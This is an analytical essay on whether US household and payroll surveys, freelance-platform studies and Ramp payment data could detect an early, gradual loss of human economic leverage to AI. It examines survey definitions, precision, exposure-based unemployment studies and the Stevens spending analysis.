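# Can Labour Statistics Detect a Gradual Loss of Human Economic Power to AI?

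## Gradual disempowerment and how work is counted

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a contrast to the scenario that AI safety researchers discuss more often, in which a powerful system seizes control abruptly. A slow loss should leave traces, and the obvious place to look for them is the data that governments already collect on who works, for how long and for what pay. But the loss may start among freelancers and people who find work through apps, whom labour statistics record less well than people with ordinary jobs.

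### Why institutions need people

Firms and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly for explicit reasons, such as voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason that nobody designed, which they call implicit alignment. A firm needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers and officials, so neither can drift very far from what those people will put up with. This safeguard is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever managed without human labour.

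Replacement would weaken the safeguard gradually. Once AI can do a task as well as a person for less money, a firm that switches gains an advantage, and its rivals follow even if their managers would rather not. Wages then become a smaller share of total income, and since most people live on their wages, their spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Strikes hurt employers less, so unions lose leverage. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has less to fear from citizens who stop working. None of this requires a hostile AI, or even a decision that looks reckless at the time. The steps also reinforce each other, because those who gain from replacement can spend the money on politics and media to prevent laws that might have slowed it.

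People can stay well off, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, and it would be hard to detect from wages.

One objection is that slave economies depended very heavily on human labour, yet this did not protect the people who did the work. Being needed helps only those who can refuse, so labour can be at most one part of the safeguard, which is all that Kulveit and colleagues claim. A more important question is how completely AI replaces human labour. Earlier machines took over some tasks and often raised the value of the tasks left to people. If AI does the same, workers can still withhold labour that the economy needs. The pessimistic case requires AI to compete with people across most kinds of work, including any new kinds that appear.

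### Leverage and jobs

Economic leverage is the influence people have because others would lose something if people withheld their work, spending or taxes. It is not the same as having a job.

Suppose a publisher employs twelve translators, and a one-week strike would cost it $60,000 in late deliveries. The publisher buys a translation system and keeps all twelve, on the same pay and hours, to check the drafts. It could ship the drafts unchecked if it had to, so a one-week strike would now cost it only $3,000. An employment survey would record no change, but the translators' threat to strike would give them far less leverage when they next ask for a raise or object to the publisher's plans. Someone can also be unemployed and have plenty of leverage, such as a nurse between jobs in a town short of nurses.

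Job counts are still useful here, because a publisher that no longer needs twelve translators will probably not pay twelve forever. But lost jobs are a late and imperfect sign of lost leverage, and how late may depend on the contract. If the twelve had been freelancers, who often sell just one task, the publisher could simply have stopped sending them work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, an article by researchers who study online freelance markets, explains that an ordinary job bundles many tasks, such as email, meetings and managing people, under a contract that adjusts slowly, so AI can take over some of the tasks without ending the job. Early adoption might therefore not show in conventional employment statistics.

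### Freelance, platform and informal work

Freelance work is work that a self-employed person does for clients, whether or not a platform arranges it. Platform work is tasks that people get and are paid for through an app or website, such as driving for Uber or writing through Upwork. Informal work is paid work outside formal employment, tax or social security arrangements.

The categories overlap because each is defined by a different feature of the work. A copywriter who finds clients on Upwork and declares none of the income is doing all three. A designer who has her own clients and pays her taxes is only a freelancer. A dishwasher who takes his wages in cash from a restaurant does informal work but is not a freelancer.

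"Gig work" has no settled meaning. Some people use it only for app-based work, while others include temporary staff and every kind of contractor. The United Nations Development Programme's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) uses "online gig work" to cover both employees and independent contractors, and both paid and unpaid tasks. It also describes Upwork and Fiverr as places where "gig workers or freelancers" bid for projects, as though the words were interchangeable. It cites an estimate of 435 million gig workers worldwide in 2023, or 12 percent of the global job market. Changing the definition can change such an estimate substantially, even if nobody's work changes.

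### How the two US surveys count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for labour data, publishes the results of two monthly employment surveys together. In the Current Population Survey, or household survey, people answer questions about their work. In the Current Employment Statistics survey, or payroll survey, employers report how many people they pay.

For the household survey, the Census Bureau approaches about 60,000 households each month and asks about a reference week, usually the Sunday-to-Saturday week that includes the 12th. The survey covers everyone aged 16 or over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, a person is employed if they did at least one hour of paid work that week or spent at least an hour working in their own business, even if the business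 earned nothing or lost money. Someone setting up as a freelancer can qualify by spending the hour looking for clients. A person is unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it within the past four weeks (people on temporary layoff need not have looked). Everyone else is outside the labour force.

A freelance illustrator whose week shrinks from forty paid hours to one still counts as employed. The survey records her shorter hours, and if she says that work is slack and she wants full-time work, it counts her among the people working part time for economic reasons, who numbered 4.8 million in October 2026. The weekly earnings series excludes all self-employed people, so if her rates halved while her hours held steady, the series would not change, though a separate annual supplement does collect income. The survey classifies workers by the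 occupation of their main job, the one with the most hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for specific occupations only once a year, with figures for broad groups in between.

The payroll survey is much larger, covering about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its active sample includes about 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs. It counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls appears twice. A job counts if the worker was paid for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The survey leaves out farm workers, domestic workers in private homes, unpaid family workers and self-employed people who have not incorporated their business.

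The Bureau of Labor Statistics states in *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* that off-the-books workers do not appear in the payroll survey and that it cannot tell how many appear in the household survey. It also acknowledges that households sometimes report independent contractors as employees. This error does not affect total employment, but it understates self-employment.

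Applied to a few invented workers, the rules give this:

| Worker | Kind of work | Household survey | Payroll survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter on an agency's staff | Ordinary employment | One employed person | One job |
| Designer with her own clients, not incorporated | Freelance | One self-employed person | Absent |
| Teacher who writes through Upwork in the evenings | Employment, plus freelance platform work | One employed person, listed as a teacher | The teaching job only |
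| Contractor who drives for two ride-hailing apps | Freelance platform work | One self-employed person, not a multiple jobholder | Absent |
| Dishwasher who takes wages in cash | Informal | Employed, if the household mentions it | Absent |

If AI eliminates the teacher's evening work, both surveys still count her as one employed teacher. The household survey could show that she works fewer hours and has one job instead of two, but not that the work she lost was writing.

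### Joining two literatures

The idea that undercounted gig work could hide the start of disempowerment is an inference that combines two literatures with little overlap. Kulveit and colleagues call for early-warning indicators and propose some, but do not discuss gig work or gaps in surveys. One of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which opens with Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister, an example that has little to do with labour data.

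No published work appears to fully link gradual disempowerment to how work is counted, though some writers on statistics come close. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that data built on unemployment insurance probably undercount the workers most vulnerable to AI, because the insurance mostly excludes independent contractors and platform workers. Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* lists both AI and gig work among the things that strain traditional economic data. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study of which skills AI can perform, seems to come closest. It places much of the change on gig marketplaces and freelance networks "that fall outside conventional reporting", and warns that by the time the official numbers move, governments may be responding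 to disruption that has already happened. However, the harm it considers is badly targeted spending on retraining. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does connect a shift of production from labour to capital with stress on political systems, but its subject is explosive growth, and it finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

The link may still be right, but nobody has defended the steps in the middle. Even if AI replacing labour reduces people's leverage and surveys count freelance work poorly, we can't conclude that official data would miss the first stage unless replacement starts with freelancers and their losses foreshadow losses elsewhere. If freelance translators lose their work and salaried translators never do, the gap in the data hides the freelancers' hardship, but we learn very little from it about human influence.

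### Five tests for an early-warning indicator

An early-warning indicator is a measure that reliably changes before the harm is large, and early enough for someone to act. Any candidate has to do reasonably well on coverage, speed, precision, attribution to AI, and independence from interested parties.

A source covers a change if it records the work in which the change happens. A source can leave out the worker by design, as the payroll survey does with an unincorporated freelancer. It can also count the worker but miss the change, as the household survey does with the teacher's evening writing. The second failure is harder to notice because the total looks complete.

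The official surveys are fairly fast. The Bureau published October 2026's figures on 6 November, about three weeks after the reference week ended. First estimates are provisional, and in the same release the Bureau raised September's payroll gain from 29,000 to 60,000. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, finds that payroll revisions tend to be small but have grown in recent years. Slower sources can still be useful if the harm develops even more slowly, because a one-year lag matters much less if people lose their leverage over thirty years than if they lose it over three.

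A source's precision determines the smallest change that can be distinguished from chance. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the payroll survey shows a rise of 50,000 jobs, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 72,000 to a gain of 172,000, so nobody can say with confidence that employment rose. The household survey is much less precise. A monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant, compared with about 122,000 in the payroll survey. The rise of 463,000 in household employment in October 2026 was therefore not statistically significant.

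Suppose 100,000 freelance writers lost all their work in a single month and found nothing else. The fall in total household employment would be less than a sixth of the smallest change the survey can detect. If this continued for a year, 1.2 million people would lose their work, and quarterly and annual averages are more precise than monthly figures, so a sustained loss would probably show up eventually. The survey's quality is also declining. *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that response rates have fallen significantly over a decade and that the government last enlarged the sample in 2001, and it calls for a larger one.

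Identifying the cause is harder, because employment falls for many reasons and most of them reverse. If translators lose their jobs in a recession, that does not show that publishers have stopped needing them. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, but Beech points out that the question is yes-or-no and that nobody has linked the answers to what happens to those firms' workers, even though the Bureau holds data on both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly questions on AI adoption to the household survey. Even good adoption data would solve only part of the problem. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power by doing so.

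Independence matters because some of the most detailed records belong to companies with a stake in what those records show. A freelance marketplace has reason to look healthy to investors, and an AI company may want its product to seem useful but not destructive. Either could bias the published data without falsifying anything, by choosing which figures to publish, changing a category, or stopping publication. Beech argues that the federal government should collect the data itself, partly because private surveys may be biased. But public collection depends on a functioning government. There are no household survey data for October 2025 because a federal shutdown stopped the interviews.

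## The case that official surveys would show a serious loss

The household survey is imprecise in any single month, but it has a category for nearly everyone who loses work. A translator who loses clients may give up translating and look for another job, which makes her unemployed. She may retire, which takes her out of the labour force, or become a teaching assistant, which changes her occupation. If she carries on with fewer clients, her hours fall. The survey records all four outcomes, for freelancers as well as employees. If AI took work from millions of people, at least one of these figures would very likely change.

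This argument can hold even if surveys undercount freelancers. Suppose ten million people freelance and the survey records six million of them. If AI then drives a fifth of the ten million out of freelancing, the true number falls to eight million and the recorded number to 4.8 million. Both recorded numbers are far too low, but the survey correctly shows a 20 percent fall. This works only if the survey keeps recording the same share of freelancers. If better questions raised that share from 60 to 75 percent over the same period, the recorded number would stay at six million and the survey would show no loss.

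Unemployment may be the best single figure to watch. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that most serious harm to workers should include a period of higher unemployment while people look for other work. Unemployed people also report their last job in the survey, so researchers can check whether an increase comes from occupations that AI affects. Job advertisements are harder to interpret, because a fall in openings for one role may coincide with a rise for a related one.

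### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tests for a wider kind of change. As its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. They measure how far the mix of occupations has moved with a dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}|$$

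Here $s_{i,0}$ is the share of all workers who were in occupation $i$ at the start, and $s_{i,t}$ is the share in that occupation later. An invented economy with three occupations shows how it works:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share later | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Drivers | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The changes add up to 10 points, which the formula halves to 5 because the sum includes every shift twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another. An index of 5 means 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

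The Yale Budget Lab calculates the index from the household survey, starting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compares the result with the years when personal computers and the internet were spreading. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was not large and had begun before AI was common at work. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Lab's newest analysis, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix still did not clearly follow AI's arrival. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a follow-up study that allowed for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations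 and reached a similar conclusion.

This is good evidence against a large reshuffling of the workforce, but much weaker evidence about the early stage of one, because small occupations barely affect the index. About 160 million people work in the United States. If an occupation of 300,000 people disappeared and all of them found other kinds of work, the index would rise by less than 0.2 points. If AI destroyed half the jobs in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same and the index would be zero, though job losses on that scale would be obvious without it.

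Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, objects that the Yale researchers' tools cannot detect how work has changed, since job categories stay the same while the tasks inside them change. The publisher's translators who now check machine drafts are still classified as translators. Most change may be of this kind. The labour economist Guy Berger expects more disruption within roles than across them, and in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) he says he is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. If he is right about both, the index could show little change even as work changes a great deal.

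### Unemployment among exposed workers

Researchers have also tested whether unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, meaning a larger share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, sorts workers in the household survey into five equal groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

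Eckhardt and Goldschlag then checked whether exposed workers were leaving in some other way. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force within a year, and the share who did had been roughly flat since 2022. Exposed workers were also moving to less exposed occupations less often than in 2018. Industries that employ many exposed workers kept growing. They repeated the analysis with five measures of exposure and got broadly the same results. On two of the measures, though, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Researchers had built both measures by asking a language model to judge which tasks AI could do.

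SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, has since rerun the main test with data into 2026. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. SIEPR's conclusion that there is little evidence of significant job losses from AI is fair. But the most exposed group's advantage had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08 in about a year, because its unemployment kept rising after the least exposed group's had levelled off. Some of this could be noise, and it could reverse, but it is a reason not to rely on the 2025 result when describing 2026.

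Comparing workers by exposure at all can also be misleading, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag illustrate with a firm that has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm fills her free time with work the other two used to do, so it needs fewer people. Somebody loses a job because of AI, but that person was in a less exposed occupation. In a comparison by exposure, this would look like evidence that AI is harmless, or even that it protects the people who use it.

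Massenkoff and McCrory measure exposure to AI by counting only tasks for which people already use Claude at work, with more weight on automated use. They compare the most exposed quarter of workers, which includes computer programmers and customer service representatives, with the 30 percent whose jobs had no measurable exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. These groups had different unemployment rates long before ChatGPT, so they measure changes in the gap between them. If unemployment rose from 3.0 to 3.6 percent among exposed workers and from 6.0 to 6.5 percent among the rest, the estimated effect would be 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that raises unemployment equally in both groups, such as an ordinary slowdown, so it would also miss harm from AI that fell on both equally.

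Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group since the release of ChatGPT, but the increase was indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that the test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. It should therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. It should also detect a more extreme case in which employers laid off the most exposed tenth of all workers, raising unemployment to 43 percent in the exposed group and from 4 to 13 percent in the whole country.

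The same limit allows for a lot of harm. A quarter of American workers is about 40 million people, so 1 point is about 400,000 of them. The main estimate is also an average over more than three years. If exposed workers' unemployment had been normal until it rose by 2 points in the final six months, the average increase would be about 0.3 points. Some sign of the jump would appear in the month-by-month chart, but with wider margins of error.

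Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells the technology. But the unemployment data are public, so outsiders can repeat that half of the test with any measure of exposure they choose.

### Slower hiring

Unemployment figures can miss young people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report and may not be actively searching. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Entry into unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month, while entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. On average, the rate of entry into exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022. That fall is barely statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25. The young people who did not enter exposed jobs may have stayed in their old jobs,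 taken different ones or gone back to college. Even so, the result is consistent with the payroll-company records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyse in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026).

Later work with the household survey has found clearer signs of slow hiring. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that since 2023 the chance of an unemployed person finding a job has fallen most in occupations highly exposed to AI. Before that, job-finding rates for workers with high and low exposure had moved closely together through booms and recessions. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these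 occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

Massenkoff and McCrory, by contrast, found no significant change in the gap between exposed and unexposed workers. Different measures of exposure may explain part of the discrepancy, since the Richmond researchers used one that compares job tasks with AI patents. The way unemployment responds to changes in job finding may explain more. If a share $s$ of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at about $s/(s+f)$. With $s$ at 1 percent and $f$ at 30 percent, that is 3.2 percent. If $f$ drops to 25 percent, unemployment rises to 3.8 percent. Anyone looking for a job would notice that finding one had become a sixth less likely, but a test that detects differences of 1 point would probably miss the 0.6-point rise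 in unemployment.

The amount that might be due to AI is still limited. The rate at which people left unemployment fell between July 2023 and March 2026, and in *Aggregate or Structural* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso estimate how much each group of workers contributed to the fall. The rate fell most for people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, but they account for at most a third of the total fall because they make up a small share of the unemployed. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. The economists do attribute the gap between groups to AI, and they note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading.

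Recent graduates ought to be the most sensitive group, but the evidence on them conflicts. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey up to August 2026. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment that summer compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Someone with a computing degree who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment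 rate alone would miss some of this loss.

The Richmond and Cleveland results are probably the best support for the view that official surveys would show a serious loss, because they suggest that the household survey already shows a moderate one. They are less encouraging about early warning, because the change began around 2023 and these analyses appeared between August and November 2026.

### How small a change the survey can detect

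The household survey has become less precise just as researchers need more detail from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) told Congress in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* that the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. Over the last 15 years, the percentage of households that respond has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s. In November 2025 it was 64 percent, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and fewer than 50 answers can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 points. A rise of 0.18 points now takes two months to become statistically significant, up from one.

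That is tolerable for the country as a whole. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau had met its own goals for precision and that expert users were generally satisfied with the monthly jobs report, though it warned that falling response rates put quality at risk. The problem is measuring small groups. If there were 100,000 freelance writers, about 29 would be in the sample, and if a tenth of them gave up writing, about three people would change their answers. Researchers can combine several months of data, but the survey interviews the same households repeatedly, so a year of data contains much less information than twelve separate samples would. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that the survey is also too small to divide narrow age groups by exposure to AI, which a study of young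 workers most needs to do.

Nonresponse can also cause errors that a larger sample would not fix. If people who lose work become harder to reach, perhaps because they move in with relatives, the survey will record a shrinking share of them, and the remaining respondents will look better off than the population. The Census Bureau adjusts for age, sex and similar traits, but it cannot adjust for lost clients that nobody reported. The undercount would then change over time, so the survey would get the trend wrong as well as the level.

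Money is part of the problem. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that the Bureau's funding had fallen by more than 20 percent since 2010 after inflation. At one point the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, said it might have to cut 5,000 households from the monthly sample. President Trump dismissed her in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. The shutdown that autumn prevented the survey's October interviews and had lasting effects. The Atlanta Fed's *More than Missing Data* (2026) notes that year-on-year comparisons are missing for October 2026 too, and that households seem to have become less willing to respond. The gap also interrupted the series of monthly interviews that researchers use to measure how quickly people find jobs.

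The Bureau of Labor Statistics wants to let people answer online, which would reach some who refuse interviews. But people may answer a question about job search differently on a screen than to an interviewer, and that alone could change the measured unemployment rate. The Bureau therefore proposes to run a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the existing one for about 18 months, as part of a plan costing some $60 million a year. Without this overlap, it could be very hard to tell an effect of AI from an effect of the new questionnaire.

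### When a freelancer earns less

More money and a bigger sample would not help a survey detect the most likely kind of freelance loss. When demand for an employee's work falls, her employer may keep her on at the same pay for a while and then dismiss her, and the survey records the dismissal. A freelancer has no employer to dismiss her, so she cuts her rates, accepts worse projects and spends more of the week looking for clients. The survey still counts her as employed, because one hour of work a week is enough.

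Suppose 200,000 freelance illustrators earn $50,000 a year each, and image generators reduce their income by 40 percent, a combined loss of $4 billion a year. If they all keep working as illustrators, unemployment, the mix of occupations and the hiring figures do not change. If a tenth eventually give up and look for other work, that is 20,000 people, or about six survey respondents. If the rest work the same hours at lower rates, only the annual income supplement would show their loss.

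Defenders of the surveys can reply that this cannot go on forever, because people who cannot live on their earnings eventually look for other work and then show up in the statistics. That seems right, so a loss affecting millions would eventually become visible. The delay depends on how long people can put up with a falling income, which could easily be years for someone with savings or a partner who earns.

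The national figures show no collapse so far. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, while people out of work for six months or more make up a growing share of job seekers. Graduates are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but less so than before, which fits the evidence that white-collar workers are taking longer to find work.

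## The case for watching freelance platforms and company spending

When a freelancer loses work, the change appears first in her clients' accounts. Suppose a retailer orders forty product descriptions a month from a freelance copywriter, at $50 each. In March an employee tries a chatbot, and in April the retailer orders only ten. Its monthly payments to her fall from $2,000 to $500, but the household survey still counts her as employed.

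The companies that process such payments and the platforms that arrange the work can see this happen across thousands of clients. Ramp, a US company whose software manages business spending, argues that this is where to look for the first effects of AI.

### Why freelancers might go first

*AI's first substitution*, an article by Ramp's lead economist, argues that AI's effect on the total workforce could take years to show because the workforce includes so many nurses, chefs and construction workers. It says economists should therefore look at the workers firms can replace most easily, such as freelancers. A firm can let a freelancer's contract expire and not post a new one, without paying severance or going through a formal process. Freelancers also tend to sell well-defined tasks, such as writing a blog post, designing a logo or fixing some code. These tasks require little knowledge of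 the client's business, and language models do them well.

Ramp adds that researchers who track "AI-exposed" jobs have to redefine the category whenever models improve. Payment data avoid this problem because they record what firms bought. The article calls the shift away from freelancers a blind spot for policymakers, since freelancers lack unemployment insurance and the usual policies for displaced workers do not reach them.

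The argument about friction is convincing, but low friction also makes freelance spending sensitive to many things besides AI. Firms that need to save money in a downturn can cut freelancers first, and firms unsure how many staff they will need may hire more freelancers because they can drop them later. A fall in total freelance spending is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is more informative if the fall is largest in the tasks that AI does best.

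### The first platform studies

Several studies made that comparison soon after ChatGPT's release. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork before and after the release. Those in heavily affected occupations, such as writing and editing, won about 2 percent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as freelancers in less affected occupations. Freelancers with strong records on the platform saw declines too.

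Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients' job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted posts by the skills required. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or rose.

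The estimates range from 2 to 50 percent because the studies measured different things. A writer who gets fewer writing jobs can bid for other work, so her total contracts fall by less than the number of writing jobs posted. Narrow categories also show larger falls than broad ones, which mix tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly.

All three results are relative to a comparison group, which AI can also affect indirectly. If a client saves money on writing and spends it on video editing, writing posts fall and video posts rise, and the gap between them overstates the loss to freelancers as a whole. If displaced writers start editing video and push down rates there, a study of earnings understates the harm. These studies are good evidence that clients replaced some freelance work with AI almost immediately. But they covered models far weaker than today's, so their numbers are a poor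 guide to the size of the effect now.

### Following the money inside firms

The early studies observed freelancers and job posts, but not what clients did instead of hiring freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines this using payment records from Ramp, where Stevens is director of applied science. It tracks how much each firm paid to freelance marketplaces and to AI companies, by corporate card or bank transfer, between the third quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025.

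The marketplaces are Upwork, Fiverr and five others, including Toptal and PeoplePerHour. The only AI companies included are OpenAI and Anthropic, because payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for AI are hard to separate from payments for their other products. The sample consists of firms that were already spending through Ramp in 2021 and bought from a marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

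Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

AI's share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending was presumably for something other than replacing these freelancers. Part of the fall in the marketplaces' share may also come from growth in other spending. For example, if a firm first used Ramp for its cards and later paid its rent through it too, its freelance share would fall even if it paid freelancers as much as before. According to Stevens, growth in marketplace spending turned negative by the third quarter of 2024, well after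 the share had started to shrink.

To estimate AI's own effect, Stevens uses difference-in-differences, as Massenkoff and McCrory did with unemployment. He assumes that firms which relied heavily on marketplaces before ChatGPT had more to gain from AI, and tests whether they changed their spending more than firms which relied on them little. In simplified form, the model is:

$$s_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \delta_t E_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

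Here $s_{i,t}$ is the share of firm $i$'s spending that goes to marketplaces in quarter $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between firms, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs anything that affects all firms in a given quarter. $E_i$ is the firm's exposure, in four levels based on its marketplace share in the second quarter of 2022, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\delta_t$ measures how much more the marketplace share changed at exposed firms than at the rest. Stevens estimates the model again with the share spent on AI as the outcome, and divides the second $\delta_t$ by the first to get the extra AI spending for each dollar cut from marketplaces.

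Two invented firms show what the division does:

| Firm | Freelance share, 2022 | Freelance share, 2025 | AI share, 2022 | AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user of freelancers | 20% | 4% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Light user of freelancers | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The heavy user cut its freelance share by 15 points more than the light user did, and raised its AI share by 0.8 points more. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05 of extra AI spending for each extra dollar cut from freelance spending. Both gaps match those Stevens found between the most and least exposed firms.

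Stevens reports $0.03 per dollar for the most exposed group. He reports $0.30 for the next group, but that group's freelance share fell by only 2 points, and the result is statistically significant only in the final quarter. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two. A figure of $0.03 would be a 33-fold saving, but Stevens describes it as 20- to 25-fold. He is also unclear about who the most exposed firms are. He calls them a quartile, which suggests a quarter of the sample, but also says they spent at least 75 percent of their money on marketplaces, which would make them very unusual.

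The low estimate also depends on what the method subtracts. In the example, the heavy user spent a total of $0.21 on AI for each dollar it cut from freelancers. The method gets $0.05 by subtracting the 2.5 points of AI spending that the light user also added. This is correct only if those 2.5 points have nothing to do with freelance work, which isn't the case if the heavy user now writes its product descriptions with a subscription it would have bought anyway. Neither figure includes the time staff spend writing prompts and checking the results.

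### Would the spending have fallen anyway?

The way Stevens chose his sample is probably the biggest problem. Every firm in it was buying freelance work in early 2022, and firms that started later were left out, so the number of buyers could only stay the same or fall. Many firms use a marketplace for one project, such as a new website, and then stop. If a fifth of buyers stopped each year for ordinary reasons and none came back, 49 percent would have stopped after three years even if AI had no effect. Stevens found that a little over half had stopped. The true rate of ordinary departures could be much lower than a fifth, but Stevens does not estimate it.

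Comparing exposed firms with less exposed ones only partly solves this, because Stevens measures exposure in a single quarter. A firm that happened to be rebuilding its website that spring would be in the most exposed group, and its freelance share would drop when the website was finished. One check would be to run the same analysis on something AI cannot provide, such as catering. If firms that spent heavily on catering in early 2022 had also cut that spending sharply by 2025, the freelance result would be much weaker evidence of an effect from AI.

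Stevens also reports that the most exposed firms spent significantly more on marketplaces in the last quarter of 2021 than in early 2022, so their share had begun to fall before ChatGPT was released. Difference-in-differences relies on the groups moving in parallel until the event, and here they may not have. He correctly replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted, but with only five full quarters of data before the release, it is hard to tell whether that fall was a continuation of the earlier decline.

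A dating error makes this problem slightly worse. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, but Stevens dates it to October and treats the third quarter of that year as the start of the AI period. That quarter came before the release, so it should have been used to test whether the groups were moving in parallel.

Some of the missing money may also have gone to freelancers directly. A client who finds a good designer on Upwork has a reason to pay her outside the platform next time, to avoid its fees. Ramp's records would then show a cut in marketplace spending with no matching rise in AI spending. That would look like very cheap automation, even though the designer is still doing the work.

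Leaving out AI vendors pushes the estimate in the same direction. If a firm replaces an illustrator with a specialised image generator or Google's models, the study records the lost freelance spending but none of the AI spending that replaced it. Stevens acknowledges that he also cannot see what firms spend on infrastructure or on extra engineers to run AI.

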